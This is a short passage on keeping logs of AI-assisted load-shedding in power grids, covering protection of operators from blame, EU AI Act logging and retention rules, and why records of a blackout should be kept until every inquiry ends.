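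Logs can also protect operators from unfair blame. If a log shows that a list of 50 feeders appeared two minutes before the deadline, investigators can ask why the company expected anyone to check the list in that time. Operators may worry that managers will use the same log against them, so the company should say beforehand who may read it and for what purpose.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That is too short for a major blackout, because inquiries can take longer. ENTSO-E's final report on the April 2025 Iberian blackout came out in 2026, and FERC's report on New York's 1977 blackout came out in 1978. A company should keep the full record of any load-shedding until every inquiry into it has finished.
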